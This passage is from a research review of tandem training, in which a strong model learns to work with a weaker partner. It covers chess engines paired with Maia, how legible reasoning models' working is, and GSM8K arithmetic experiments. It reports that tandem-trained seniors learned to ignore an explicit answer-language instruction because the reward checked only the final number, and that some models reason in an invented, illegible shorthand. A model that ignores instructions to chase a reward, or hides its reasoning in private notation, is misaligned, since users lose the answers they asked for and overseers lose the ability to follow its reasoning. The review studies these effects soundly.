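Changing the agent caused no loss. Shortening the record to 300 characters caused a loss of 0.82. The largest part of the loss, 1.82, came from writing each note from the previous note and a single round of play. Liu's explanation is that some rules take several rounds to work out, and by then earlier writers have left out the observations that would have revealed them, because they didn't know those observations mattered. Picking the worst games may exaggerate this effect. Over all 56 games, access to the record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 loss. For a weaker model, gpt-5.6-terra, shortening the record once caused about as much loss as summarising it repeatedly.

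Tandem training hides nothing from either partner, so this kind of loss cannot occur during training, and the senior gets no practice avoiding it.

### Reasoning that a weaker model can use

Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, and a partner who takes over partway has to continue from that working. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested how much this working helps a weaker model. They collected reasoning from 12 openly available models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles from law-school admission tests. They cut off each piece of reasoning at many points and had two small models try to finish the problem from there. Their measure, transfer utility, is the small models' accuracy averaged over all the cut-off points. They used only problems that all 12 models had solved,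 so a model could not score higher just by being right more often.

The most accurate model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, came 11th out of 12 for transfer utility. But the third and fourth most accurate, Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, came first and third, and a model of average accuracy came last. Roytburg and colleagues report a weak negative correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, which hardly changes when they control for reasoning length. This may overstate the relationship, because the correlation between the 12 models' ranks for overall accuracy and for transfer utility is only about −0.17, which is indistinguishable from chance with so few models. Solo accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how usable a model's reasoning is, but the data do not show that greater accuracy makes the reasoning less usable.

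Models that wrote at length often did well. OpenReasoning-32B ranked second and averaged 5,716 tokens per problem, while Gemma-3-12B ranked seventh and averaged 686. To test whether long reasoning helped simply by stating the answer early, Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the text before the correct answer first appeared, and the ranking stayed much the same. They also found that transfer utility helped predict how well weak models could check reasoning in mathematics and logic, but less so for problems that depend on facts.

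Some models' reasoning departs from ordinary language. Jiao and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which mixed languages without being told to. They also cite a 2026 ARC Prize Foundation report on how GPT-6 Astra played ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games where the player has to discover how each one works. Astra solved games while planning in an algebraic shorthand it had invented.

Illegible reasoning may even contribute to performance. Jiao and colleagues cite evidence that part of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from the places where a trained model's word choices differ most from the original model's. To support the view that illegibility is tied to capability, they also cite Jose (2025), which used an AI judge to look for meaningless text in models' reasoning. If so, making the reasoning readable could make models somewhat less capable. Astra's shorthand shows that strong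 performance and a private notation can occur together, but not that the performance depends on the notation. A partner who knew the notation might also find it easier to follow than prose.

Comparisons between finished models cannot show whether solo training causes any of these problems. GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi-K2-Thinking differ in size, training data and probably what their developers rewarded. A causal test needs two initially identical models, one trained alone and the other with a partner. Jiao and colleagues ran such an experiment, and the model trained alone kept 94.3% of its solo score when a weaker partner took alternate steps. The gap is much more striking in chess, where Leela is a worse partner for Maia than engines adapted to Maia are.

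It is also unclear whether text that is hard for a small model is hard for a person. A small model can read thousands of tokens of repetitive working without tiring, and that working scores well on transfer utility if it leads the model to the answer. Roytburg and colleagues acknowledge that wordiness adds to the mental load on human readers. A mathematician might well prefer the shorter, less repetitive reasoning of GPT-OSS-120B, which helped the small models very little. People may also lose less than models do when they pass on what they have learned. Liu modelled the note-passing experiment on a 2021 study by Tessler and colleagues, in which chains of people left messages for one another about unfamiliar video games and learned about as fast as individuals who kept playing. The two studies used different games, and players in the human study could pass on a route as well as a rule. People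 can play Liu's games too, so a direct comparison is possible.

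## Chess engines trained to share a game with a weaker player

Chess provided the first evidence that an engine can become a better partner while losing much of its solo strength. Hamade and colleagues built three strong engines, called seniors, to share a game with a weak partner, called the junior. Each senior, teamed with the junior, beat Leela teamed with an identical junior, although all three lost heavily to Leela in ordinary chess. Hamade and colleagues call this skill-compatibility, the ability of a strong agent to do well when a much weaker one makes some of the decisions. Better partnership doesn't fully explain the wins, because the seniors also profited from the opposing junior's mistakes.

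### Two ways to share a game

In Stochastic Tag Team, a coin flip before each move decides which partner plays it. Each team pairs a strong player, the senior, with a weaker one, the junior. The senior has to leave positions its junior can handle while holding off the opposing senior, and it can also gain by creating problems for the opposing junior. Hamade and colleagues compare the arrangement to a self-driving car that must be ready to hand over to a person at any moment.

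In Hand and Brain, a format popular with grandmasters and amateurs, the senior is the brain, which names a type of piece, and the junior is the hand, which chooses a move with a piece of that type. Hamade and colleagues liken this to an AI system that narrows down a list of stocks and leaves the final pick to a person. Strong human players already adapt to their partners in this game. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura has said that when he is the brain for a weaker hand, he often picks moves that are not the best but suit his partner.

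The junior in most of the experiments was Maia 1100, the weakest version of Maia. In Hand and Brain, it chose its move at random according to its predicted probabilities, so that the brain could not know exactly which move it would play. The baseline senior was a small version of Leela with a limited search. Hamade and colleagues put its rating at about 3050, which is still superhuman.

### Three seniors, one of them trained

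Besides its policy, Leela's neural network also outputs a value, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. During a game, a search uses the policy to decide which continuations to explore and the value to evaluate the positions they lead to. Maia's network has the same two outputs, but Maia normally plays without a search. The three seniors combine these parts in different ways.

TREE adds search to Maia. It explores future positions using only Maia's policy and value, so it concentrates on the continuations a player like Maia would probably choose. It needs no superhuman engine and no further training, and it works the same way in both games. In Hand and Brain, it names the type of piece it would move.

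EXP is the senior that averages over who might play the next two moves. In Tag Team it chooses the move

$$m^*=\arg\max_m\ \tfrac14\sum_{s\in\{00,01,10,11\}} w(m,s),$$

where the first digit of $s$ shows who replies for the opposing team and the second shows who then moves for EXP's own team, with 1 for the senior and 0 for the junior. The term $w(m,s)$ is the estimated chance of winning after those two further moves. In Hand and Brain, EXP considers each type of piece in turn, averages the chance of winning over the moves Maia is likely to make with it, and names the type with the highest average. To keep the cost manageable, Hamade and colleagues limited EXP to five candidate moves in Tag Team and to Maia's three likeliest moves for each piece in Hand and Brain. They describe it as a kind of gold standard, since it has accurate models of the players and uses them for exactly the game being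 played.

Hamade and colleagues made ATT by training Leela further on the 10,000 games between Leela–Maia teams, setting aside a fifth of them for checks. The training made small adjustments to Leela's network. Its value output learned to predict how positions turn out when Maia may make the next move, and its policy output learned to predict the moves of both partners. During play, ATT uses an ordinary search and needs no separate model of Maia. Generating the games took about 10 hours and training took about 3, on modest hardware. Each of the two games has its own version of ATT.

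Only ATT counts as tandem training in the strict sense. The results for TREE and EXP show that adapting to a junior can improve results, but not that training can produce the adaptation. The result of the shared game affected ATT through its estimates of the chance of winning, whereas in the later work on language models it reinforces the model's own successful actions.

### Weaker engines, stronger teams

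Hamade and colleagues scored each match by win share, which is a team's points (1 for a win, half for a draw) divided by the number of games. Equal teams would score 50% each. Matches lasted between 1,000 and 10,000 games. In Tag Team, the researchers played every sequence of coin flips twice, with the teams swapping colours, so that neither side could benefit from lucky flips.

| Senior | Tag Team, against Leela and Maia | Hand and Brain, against Leela and Maia | Ordinary chess, alone against Leela |
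|---|---|---|---|
| TREE | 56.5% | 60.0% | 0.5% |
| EXP | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14.0% |
| ATT | 55.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% |
| Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

The standard error is at most 0.5 points for the three seniors' team scores and at most 1.5 points elsewhere. The last column gives results for the Tag Team versions of EXP and ATT. The Hand and Brain version of ATT scored even lower against Leela, at 4.5%, and the Hand and Brain version of EXP can't play alone because it only names piece types. In a separate set of Hand and Brain figures, EXP scores 55.0% and ATT 56.0%, a discrepancy too small to affect the conclusions.

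On the usual chess rating scale, a score of 12.5% corresponds to a deficit of about 340 points, and 55% to an advantage of about 35. ATT was thus a much weaker player than Leela but a slightly better partner for Maia. This advantage was repeatable. When Hamade and colleagues ran the full training procedure eight times, the resulting engines scored between 53.5% and 56.0% in Tag Team.

The ordinary-chess results rule out the possibility that the new seniors won simply by being stronger than Leela. Another possible explanation is that Leela is too strong and too unlike Maia to work with it, so any weaker and more similar engine would have done better. The last row of the table tests this by using Maia, the most similar partner possible, as the senior as well as the junior. The all-Maia team scored only 7.5% in Tag Team and 27.5% in Hand and Brain. TREE differs from Maia only in having a search,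 and that was enough to turn a heavy loss into a win.

The variant of ATT whose policy learned only from Leela's moves shows the trade-off more directly. It scored 36.5% against Leela in ordinary chess, about three times as much as the standard ATT, but only 52% in Tag Team. The variant also trained on 40,000 games instead of 10,000, so the comparison isn't perfect. Hamade and colleagues suspect that including Maia's moves in the policy makes the search account for moves Maia might play, much as TREE's does. If so, more than half of ATT's five-point margin over Leela depended on learning to predict its junior, as well as on learning which positions the team tends to win.

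### Helping a partner and tricking an opponent

To find out how the seniors won, Hamade and colleagues measured how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning, in percentage points, according to a separate copy of Leela. They call this the move's loss. A perfect move has a loss of zero. The measure takes strong play as its standard, so a move that suits the junior can count as a mistake. The averages for the Tag Team games were:

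| | TREE | EXP | ATT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss by the senior | 1.91 | 1.37 | 1.43 |
| Loss by the opposing Leela | 1.15 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| Loss by the senior's own Maia | 3.57 | 3.37 | 3.77 |
| Loss by the opposing Maia | 4.46 | 4.21 | 4.19 |

All three seniors made worse moves than Leela, but the Maia on each of their teams made better moves than the Maia on Leela's. ATT's moves were 0.26 points worse than Leela's on average, while its junior's were 0.42 points better than the opposing junior's. The gap between the juniors was widest when the team was close to winning, because a weak player has the most to lose in a winning position.

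A gap between two identical juniors can arise because one plays better than usual or the other plays worse. Hamade and colleagues therefore separated three effects, whose names describe results rather than intentions. Tricking is when the senior's move leads the opposing junior into a worse reply, and helping is when the move improves the next move by the senior's own junior. Any influence that takes longer to appear counts as indirect.

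The two teams reach different positions, so the researchers could not simply compare one Maia with the other. Instead, they measured a senior's effect against that of its own partner. For tricking, they took the opposing Maia's average loss immediately after the senior had moved and subtracted its average loss immediately after the senior's junior had moved. They measured helping in a similar way over the next two moves, with separate figures for the cases in which the opposing Maia and the opposing Leela moved in between. Leela's own figures from the same games, in brackets, provide the comparison:

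| Effect, in points of winning chance | TREE (Leela) | EXP (Leela) | ATT (Leela) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking | 0.54 (−0.03) | 1.38 (−0.27) | 0.25 (−0.01) |
| Helping, opposing Maia moves in between | 0.36 (0.26) | 0.61 (0.30) | 0.21 (0.34) |
| Helping, opposing Leela moves in between | 0.46 (0.15) | 1.88 (0.12) | 0.25 (0.20) |
| Indirect, difference between the juniors | 0.56 | −0.18 | 0.37 |

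ATT tricked the opposing junior more than Leela did, but it did not help its own junior more. Its wins therefore don't show that it was a more helpful partner, at least over the next move. EXP both helped and tricked on a large scale. Read literally, the formula in the paper's supplement would make help negative, but Hamade and colleagues treat positive figures as help. The finding about ATT holds either way because its figures for helping are close to Leela's.

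ATT may also have helped more gradually, through the indirect effect. Hamade and colleagues calculated this effect from moves that no senior had made or immediately influenced, subtracting the loss of the senior's own Maia from the opposing Maia's loss. A positive figure could mean that earlier play had made the game easier for the senior's own Maia, harder for the opposing Maia, or both.

A second analysis suggests that this slower influence accounted for most of ATT's effect on the opposing Maia. In the actual games, Maia's average loss was 4.46 points after a move by ATT and 3.87 after a move by Leela, a gap of 0.59. When the researchers had both engines choose moves in the same positions, the gap shrank to between 0.08 and 0.13. So the positions ATT's team reached mattered more than the moves ATT made in them. EXP showed the reverse pattern, which fits an engine that looks only two moves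 ahead.

Hamade and colleagues also built two reduced versions of EXP. One considered only the opposing team's reply, so it could plan to trick but not to help. It scored 62.5% in Tag Team. The other calculated as if Leela would always make the opposing team's reply, which removed any reason to set traps, and scored 57.0%. Planning only to help was enough to beat Leela, but planning only to trick worked better. Hamade and colleagues suggest that tricking is easier because it requires looking less far ahead and no other player moves in between.

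This distinction matters outside chess because most shared tasks have no weak opponent to exploit. When two partners write a proof together, the senior can gain only by helping or by doing more of the work well itself. The 57.0% for the helping version of EXP is therefore a better guide to how much skill-compatibility might help in such tasks than the 66.5% for the full version. There is no equivalent figure for ATT, but comparing the scores of ATT–Maia and Leela–Maia teams against the same opponent, with no weak player on its side, could provide one.

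How the engines succeeded in Hand and Brain is less clear. Hamade and colleagues compared the hand's actual move with the one Maia would have made if it could move any piece. Only EXP improved its hand's moves on average, by 0.3 points. TREE, the most successful brain, made them 0.22 points worse. TREE's team still made better moves than Leela's, with an average loss of 3.55 against 3.76, because it faced positions in which Maia's free choice would already have been better. TREE also named the piece its hand would have moved anyway more often than Leela did, and TREE and its hand settled on the same move 60% of the time, compared with 44% for Leela and its hand. When TREE steered its hand to a different and better move, the opponents' next move lost 4.8 points on average, compared with 3.8 after a similar correction by Leela. At least part of TREE's success therefore came from tricking here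 as well.

Maia scored 40% against Leela and its hand when it played without a brain, but only 27.5% with a second Maia as its brain. A weak brain restricts the hand's choice without adding any expertise. A strong brain can correct the hand, and Hamade and colleagues conclude that the benefit of Leela's corrections outweighs the harm when the hand can't find the move Leela would have played. By their figures, Leela corrected its hand on 20% of moves, saving 5.4 points each time, and forced it into a different, usually worse move on 21%, losing 2.0 points each time. That should give a net saving of nearly 0.7 points a move, but the direct comparison shows almost none.

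### Partners the seniors had not met

A senior that suits only the exact program it was built for would be of little use to people, who vary in skill and style. Hamade and colleagues began with skill. They built a second set of seniors for Maia 1900, the strongest version of Maia then available, and tried each set with the other's junior. In the table, the first figure in each cell is for Tag Team and the second for Hand and Brain:

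| Built for, and playing with | TREE | EXP | ATT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1900, with Maia 1900 | 50.0% / 58.0% | 65.5% / 55.0% | 53.0% / 54.0% |
| Maia 1900, with Maia 1100 | 51.0% / 57.0% | 55.0% / 51.5% | 52.0% / 54.0% |
| Maia 1100, with Maia 1900 | 41.5% / 52.5% | 53.0% / 45.5% | 51.5% / 37.5% |

All the seniors built for the stronger junior still beat Leela when they played with the weaker one. When seniors built for the weaker junior played with the stronger one, three of the six combinations lost. The worst was ATT in Hand and Brain, which fell to 37.5%. Hamade and colleagues suspect that seniors built for Maia 1100 play riskier, objectively worse moves to exploit a weak opponent, and that these moves backfire when the opponent is good enough to see through them. A senior built for Maia 1900 is more cautious and loses nothing by not setting traps. If this explanation is right, a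 designer who is unsure how skilled the eventual partner will be should train with a junior at the upper end of the likely range. The failures may also be due more to the change of opponent than to the change of partner.

Hamade and colleagues next tested EXP with 23 models that imitate particular people, each trained on the games of one Lichess player between the 43rd and 83rd percentiles. For each partner, EXP used the generic Maia nearest to that player's rating. EXP's median score was 53.3%. After 3,000 games with each partner, EXP had won by a statistically significant margin with 18 of the 23, and the other five results were inconclusive. A generic model of players at about the right level therefore gave EXP some advantage with most individuals, though a much smaller one than the 66.5% it scored when its model matched its partner exactly.

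EXP scored much higher when it used a model of the individual player. In an earlier experiment with two player models, rated 1650 and 1950, it scored 57% and 53% with Maia 1900 as its guide, and 68% and 66.5% with the player's own model. TREE did slightly worse after the same change. ATT was tested only in its generic form, trained with Maia 1900, and scored 51% with each player model. The larger test with 23 models used EXP, so the only evidence that tandem training in the strict sense carries over to individual players is ATT's two narrow wins.

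After testing only juniors that had learned from human games, Hamade and colleagues used the weakened Stockfish in the last test. The EXP and ATT built for Maia 1100 both scored 44% with this partner. An EXP built for the weakened Stockfish scored 55.0% with it but 43.5% with Maia. An ATT trained with the weakened Stockfish scored 51.0% with it, hardly better than Leela, and 48.5% with Maia. The training method therefore does not work equally well for every junior, although they tuned its settings for Maia and may not have found the best ones for a different kind of engine.

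### Human players

Nobody seems to have tested these seniors with people yet. The list of papers published by Maia Chess, the project behind the engine, doesn't include such a test, and *Modeling the Centaur* also used Maia in place of a person. *Maia-2* (2024) reports a randomised experiment on Lichess, but people played against the engines, not alongside them. In that experiment, 41.2% of players asked for a rematch with the newer Maia, compared with 40.3% for the original. The rematch rate measures how much people enjoy an opponent, which may have little to do with how well they would work with a partner.

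In the closest available study, people played Hand and Brain with Maia itself. *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (Nargund, Caetano and colleagues, 2025) recruited 21 members of a local chess club, rated from 400 to 2200. Each played one full game as the partner of a Maia fixed at a rating of 1500, against a computer opponent close to the participant's own level. Before every move, the participant chose whether to be the hand or the brain. Participants knew their partner was an AI but not which one or how strong it was.

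They made 1,167 moves, 609 as the hand and 558 as the brain, and changed roles on 405 of them. They won 13 games, drew 4 and lost 4. Moves after a change of role were worse on average, with an expected loss about 29% higher in the researchers' statistical model. Switching didn't necessarily cause the mistakes, because players may have switched when they were already struggling. Small samples can also give unstable results. Yang's *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess*, from an earlier stage of the project, reported that the first eight participants switched more often in complex positions. With all 21 players, Nargund and colleagues found no significant difference in how critical the position was before a switch.

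The study does not test tandem training, because Maia learned to imitate people and not to accommodate a partner, no participant played with Leela or a tandem-trained senior for comparison, and the stronger participants were better players than Maia. Its protocol is still workable, with software for playing the game with an engine, a warm-up phase, a record of every move, questionnaires and an interview afterwards. To test tandem training, researchers could always make the person the hand and have Leela, TREE or ATT act as the brain, without revealing which, while keeping the opposing team the same throughout.

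The main obstacle is the number of games. For a win share measured over $n$ games, Hamade and colleagues give an upper limit on the standard error of

$$\text{SE}\le\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

With 21 games this is about 11 percentage points, which would obscure an advantage the size of ATT's. An experiment would need nearly 800 games to have an 80% chance of detecting a true score of 55%, and more if each person played several. Measuring the loss on each move would require fewer games, since a single game supplies dozens of moves. Online play could also provide enough games. Maia Chess's *platform v0* describes a public site with a Hand and Brain mode, so the basic setting already exists.

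The interviews suggest one way people could respond differently from Maia. When Maia is the hand, the named piece only narrows its choice of moves. Some of the human hands tried to work out why their partner had chosen that piece. One wondered whether they had missed a deeper reason, and another began to second-guess the choice. Two participants suspected the engine of playing badly on purpose. On a scale from 0 to 6, the players' average ratings were 3.0 for trust in the engine and 2.4 for team cohesion. A senior that picks second-best moves to suit its partner could provoke similar suspicion, particularly in players strong enough to notice. Maia doesn't form opinions of its partner, so games with Maia as the junior cannot measure this effect.

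## First experiments with language models on grade-school arithmetic

Solving an arithmetic problem involves no opposing team, so the senior can't win by tricking an opponent, as the chess engines partly did. West and colleagues ran the first experiments of this kind in 2025. Their seniors quickly dropped writing habits that their juniors did not share, such as using a special notation or even a different language. The reason they dropped them is less certain, because the training also taught the seniors to copy the juniors' words.

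### How two models write one answer

The two models can receive different versions of a question. The senior might get only the English text, while the junior gets a French translation, some instructions and two worked examples.

A program called the tandem decoder builds their shared answer one token at a time:

1. Both models independently propose the next token.
2. If the proposal from the model in control would continue the current word, the decoder keeps it.
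3. If that proposal would begin a new word, the decoder flips a fair coin to decide which model has control from now on, and keeps that model's proposal.
4. The decoder adds the token to the answer and both models read the result.

Suppose a solution about a farmer's milk has reached "68 gallons - 18 gallons =". The senior has control and proposes a pair of opening angle brackets, the first part of a special notation. The junior proposes the first digit of 50. The senior's proposal would start a new word, so the decoder flips the coin. If the senior wins, the brackets go into the answer and the junior has to work with them. If the junior wins, the answer continues with a plain 50, and the senior has to carry on from there. This only works if both models divide text into tokens in the same way.

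West and colleagues trained the senior with a simplified version of REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning algorithm from 1992. The pair wrote two solutions to each question, with the coin flips reversed in the second. A program checked each solution's final number. The update made every word of a correct solution more probable, including the junior's words, and ignored incorrect solutions. The senior went through the training questions once. West and colleagues chose a simple algorithm because they wanted to test the tandem idea, and they expected better algorithms to improve the results.

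### Notation and language as jargon

The questions came from GSM8K, a collection of word problems that Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. Each problem takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. West and colleagues used 7,473 problems for training and 1,319 for testing.

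The official solutions are written in ordinary sentences, but after an equals sign they repeat the calculation inside double angle brackets before giving the result, as in "68 gallons - 18 gallons = «68-18=50»50 gallons". Cobbe and colleagues added these annotations because their models often made arithmetic mistakes. When a model wrote an annotation, a calculator could supply the result. West and colleagues guessed instead that the brackets were there to make the calculations easier for a program to extract.

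A model trained on these solutions learns the notation, but a general-purpose model, such as the senior's partner, would not use it by default. West and colleagues therefore treated the notation as the senior's jargon. It suits an experiment because a program can count its uses exactly. The training contained no information about the notation, so the senior could learn to drop it only from what happened in the shared solutions.

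All the models were versions of Llama-2-7b, a small language model that Meta released in 2023. The specialist had already trained on the GSM8K training problems and solved 39% of the test problems. The general model was the chat version, prompted in English, German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian. It solved between 12% of the problems (in Serbian) and 24% (in English). West and colleagues combined these models in three settings:

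| Difference between partners | Senior | Junior | Jargon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Specialist, in English | General model, in English | Double brackets |
| Skill and language | Specialist, in English | General model, in one of the other four languages | Double brackets and English |
| Language | General model, in one language | General model, in another language | The senior's language |

After every ten updates, they tested the senior alone on the test problems. They measured notational jargon as the share of answers that contained the brackets. They measured language with an automatic detector. Because the detector was not built for text that mixes languages, they ran it on short overlapping stretches of each answer and averaged the results.

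### What the seniors stopped doing

In the skill setting, the specialist used the brackets in 99% of its answers before training and in none after 20 updates (about 3,000 rollouts, or a fifth of the training run). Its accuracy was then 33%, six percentage points below its starting accuracy and nine above the junior's.

West and colleagues trained the same specialist with the same algorithm on solutions it wrote by itself, to check whether reinforcement learning alone had removed the bracket notation. The specialist still used the brackets in 99% of its answers at every checkpoint, so something about the shared solutions must have led it to drop them.

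When the junior also worked in another language, the brackets disappeared just as quickly, but the senior took longer to stop using English. It switched completely to the junior's language within 50 updates for German, French and Serbian, and within 80 for Bulgarian, although it still received its questions in English. Its accuracy stayed above the junior's throughout.

The switch was faster when the partners differed only in language, typically taking 20 updates or fewer. But the senior never went directly from its own language to the junior's. Around the tenth update it wrote in English, which was neither partner's language. West and colleagues found that early training solutions often began as a mixture of the two partners' languages. This seemed to confuse the models, which then fell back on English, the main language of Llama-2's training data. Solutions that ended in English succeeded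 more often, so the senior learned to write English. But the frozen junior kept starting in its assigned language, and the senior eventually switched to that language too.

In this setting, tandem training brought seniors that started out less accurate than their juniors up to the juniors' level. Seniors that started out more accurate tended to lose accuracy but never fell below their juniors.

These seniors also learned to disobey their instructions. The prompt for each language other than English included an instruction to answer only in that language and a warning that any other answer would be invalid. The reward depended only on the final number, so ignoring the instruction did not reduce it. A user of such a system would ask a question in one language and get an answer in another. Answering in the junior's language is a good adaptation to the junior, but it would suit only users who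 share that language.

### Why accuracy fell

After reaching 33%, the senior's accuracy in the skill setting kept falling and settled at around 30%. With a French-speaking junior, it settled between 22% and 24%.

West and colleagues suspect the cause was discarding failed solutions. The pair solves easy problems more often than hard ones, so most of the solutions the senior learns from are to easy problems, while the test set keeps its full range of difficulty. Accuracy also fell in the solo run, from 40% to 34%, which supports this explanation.

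Other researchers have found the same bias in models that learn from their own correct answers. *Mitigating Tail Narrowing in LLM Self-Improvement via Socratic-Guided Sampling* (2024) found a smaller share of difficult problems in a model's self-generated training data than in the original data. According to *Enhancing LLM Reasoning via Critique Models with Test-Time and Training-Time Supervision* (2024), the bias grows with each round, until almost no solutions to hard problems remain. Those methods make repeated passes, whereas the tandem senior saw each question in only one batch, so the bias had less time to grow.

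However, accuracy fell by about six points in the solo run and about nine in the tandem run, so the solo run accounts for only part of the fall. On a test of 1,319 questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the difference between the runs could be partly chance. If it is real, a likely cause is that the tandem senior was also learning to write like a model that solves only 24% of the problems.

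In supplementary experiments, West and colleagues changed the training loss in two ways. They gave failed solutions a negative weight $c$, so that the senior would learn to avoid what it had done in them, and they reduced the weight $j$ on the junior's words. Apart from scaling, the loss for a set of rollouts is

$$\ell(\theta)=-\sum_y w(y)\Big[\sum_{t:\,a_t=\text{senior}}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid h_t)\;+\;j\sum_{t:\,a_t=\text{junior}}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid h_t)\Big],$$

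where $w(y)$ is 1 for a correct solution and $c$ for an incorrect one. The main experiments correspond to $c=0$ and $j=1$.

To choose the weights, they held back a tenth of the training problems and looked for the combination with which the senior and junior together solved the most of them. They deliberately ignored jargon at this stage, since in practice a trainer may not know how the two models differ. The best values were $c=-0.5$ and $j=0.2$ in the skill setting, and $c=-0.3$ and $j=0.35$ with a French-speaking junior. The seniors trained with these weights kept far more of their accuracy, and still stopped using jargon:

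| Training | Junior's language | Jargon after training | Senior's accuracy, from about 39% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo, correct solutions only | No junior | Brackets in 99% of answers | 34% |
| Tandem, original weights | English | None | About 30% |
| Tandem, adjusted weights | English | None | About 40% |
| Tandem, original weights | French | None | 22–24% |
| Tandem, adjusted weights | French | None | Above 30% |

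The third row also shows that the adjusted senior was as accurate without the brackets as it had been with them, so its accuracy did not depend on restating calculations in clean form.

West and colleagues changed both weights together in the settings they selected, so the final test scores don't show which change mattered more. Work on ordinary reinforcement learning is mixed on how useful failed solutions are. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that training on correct solutions alone quickly narrows the range of things a model tries, and that incorrect solutions are important for preserving performance on new problems. But in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025), a method that used only correct solutions came surprisingly close to more elaborate ones. With a small Llama model it averaged 27.6%, against 24.2% for a version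 of REINFORCE that gave correct and incorrect solutions equal and opposite weights. One suggested reason is that penalising a solution for its wrong final answer penalises its good steps along with the bad. This is a particular problem in tandem training, where the mistake may be the junior's. It may be why the best values of $c$ were well short of $-1$, although nobody has tested that.

### Adaptation or imitation

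In the main experiments, each time the junior wrote a plain number after an equals sign in a correct solution, the update made the senior more likely to do the same. The senior could therefore have lost its jargon just by imitating the junior, even if the jargon never caused the pair to fail.

The two influences can be separated by considering a problem so easy that the pair always solves it. Every solution then has the same weight, and there is nothing to learn about which words help. For the senior's own words at any point $h$ in the text, the updates cancel out on average:

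$$\mathbb{E}_{v\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(v\mid h)\big]=\sum_v\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(v\mid h)=\nabla_\theta\,1=0.$$

The first step works because each word $v$ appears with probability $\pi_\theta(v\mid h)$, and the last because these probabilities add up to 1. The junior's words appear with the junior's probabilities, so their updates don't cancel and keep pulling the senior's choices towards the junior's, even though the joint reward gives no reason to change.

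The solo run does not show whether handoffs made the brackets disappear, because it removed both the handoffs and the junior's text. A better comparison would train the specialist to imitate correct solutions that the junior had written alone. If the brackets disappeared just as quickly, their disappearance in the main experiments would be weak evidence that handoffs caused it.

The brackets also may not have harmed the pair's performance much. West and colleagues say that the junior does not understand the notation, but they don't report how often this led to a failed solution. The most obvious problem would be a handoff in the middle of an annotation, but annotations in GSM8K normally contain no spaces. If the decoder recognised new words by the space in front of them, as in later work by Jiao and colleagues, control could change before or after an annotation but not inside it. The junior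 would then have had to read only finished annotations, each followed by the plain result.

The English phase in the language setting has two possible explanations. A senior that has settled on English may do better by switching to German when the junior keeps writing in German, because both models handle mixed text poorly. Or it may switch because half the words it trains on are German.

The supplementary experiments offer the best evidence against pure imitation. At first sight they only weaken it, since the junior's words still had weights of 0.2 and 0.35. But the negative weight on failed solutions weakens it further, because the senior learned to avoid the junior's words in those. If the pair solves a fraction $p$ of its training problems, the average weight on a junior word is

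$$j\,\big[p+c\,(1-p)\big],$$

compared with $p$ in the main experiments. With a success rate of one half, the weight in the skill setting falls from 0.5 to 0.05, a tenth of its original size. With a success rate of one third, it falls to zero. For the French-speaking junior, about a quarter of the pull remains at one half and a seventh at one third. These figures are rough, as they assume that the junior writes in much the same way whether the pair succeeds or fails. That seems reasonable for a feature like the brackets, which the junior rarely writes in either case.

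The jargon still disappeared, which suggests that the joint reward contributed but does not prove it, because even a weak pull might change a superficial habit over a whole training run. Setting $j$ to zero and checking whether the brackets still disappear would test this directly. West and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend leaving out the junior's words in future work, as the later experiments on competition mathematics did.

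### From less jargon to clearer reasoning

In their main results, West and colleagues report how often the trained senior used jargon and how many problems it solved alone, neither of which measures handoff robustness directly. They measured the pair's joint accuracy only in the supplementary experiments, to choose the weights. The fall in jargon is therefore only indirect evidence that the seniors became better partners, and even weaker evidence that they became easier to understand.

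Both kinds of jargon are also superficial. *Calc-X and Calcformers* (2023) points out that the GSM8K solutions read as ordinary sentences once the annotations are removed. A short program that removed them could therefore do the same job as the training, and most people could probably read the annotated version without much trouble. Jargon can also be useful. In a system with Cobbe and colleagues' calculator attached, a senior that dropped the brackets would lose the calculator's help. The generating function in West and colleagues' example of an unintelligible proof is a different kind of obstacle, because removing it means finding another line of reasoning. Their experiments do not test whether tandem training can produce that kind of change.

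The experiments were also small. They used one benchmark and one family of models, and even the specialist failed on most of the problems. Answers were limited to 256 tokens, a small fraction of what current reasoning models write. Longer answers would give the senior many more chances to drift away from its partner or to repair its partner's mistakes.

No people took part in the experiments. The English-speaking junior got three-quarters of these problems wrong, so it differs in at least one important way from a person who reads English and knows some arithmetic. A model that adapts to this junior might avoid steps that the junior tends to get wrong but a person would find easy.

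## Tandem training for competition mathematics

Jiao and colleagues left the junior's words out of the training loss, which removes the main ambiguity in the arithmetic experiments. They also used much harder problems and directly tested how well the senior works with its junior. Their tandem-trained senior solved almost as many problems when the junior wrote every other step as it did alone, while an ordinarily trained senior's score fell by about three percentage points. The gain is small, and the junior was an unusually easy partner because it was a copy of the senior from before training.

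### Learning from checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes out its working and marks its final answer. The program checks only the final answer, not the working, and gives a reward of 1 if that answer matches the known one and 0 if it doesn't. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes RLVR as a standard way to turn a language model into a strong mathematical reasoner.

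A reward of 1 means more on a hard problem than on an easy one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm that Jiao and colleagues used, takes this into account by having the model attempt each problem several times and comparing the attempts with one another. If attempt $i$ earns reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{s},$$

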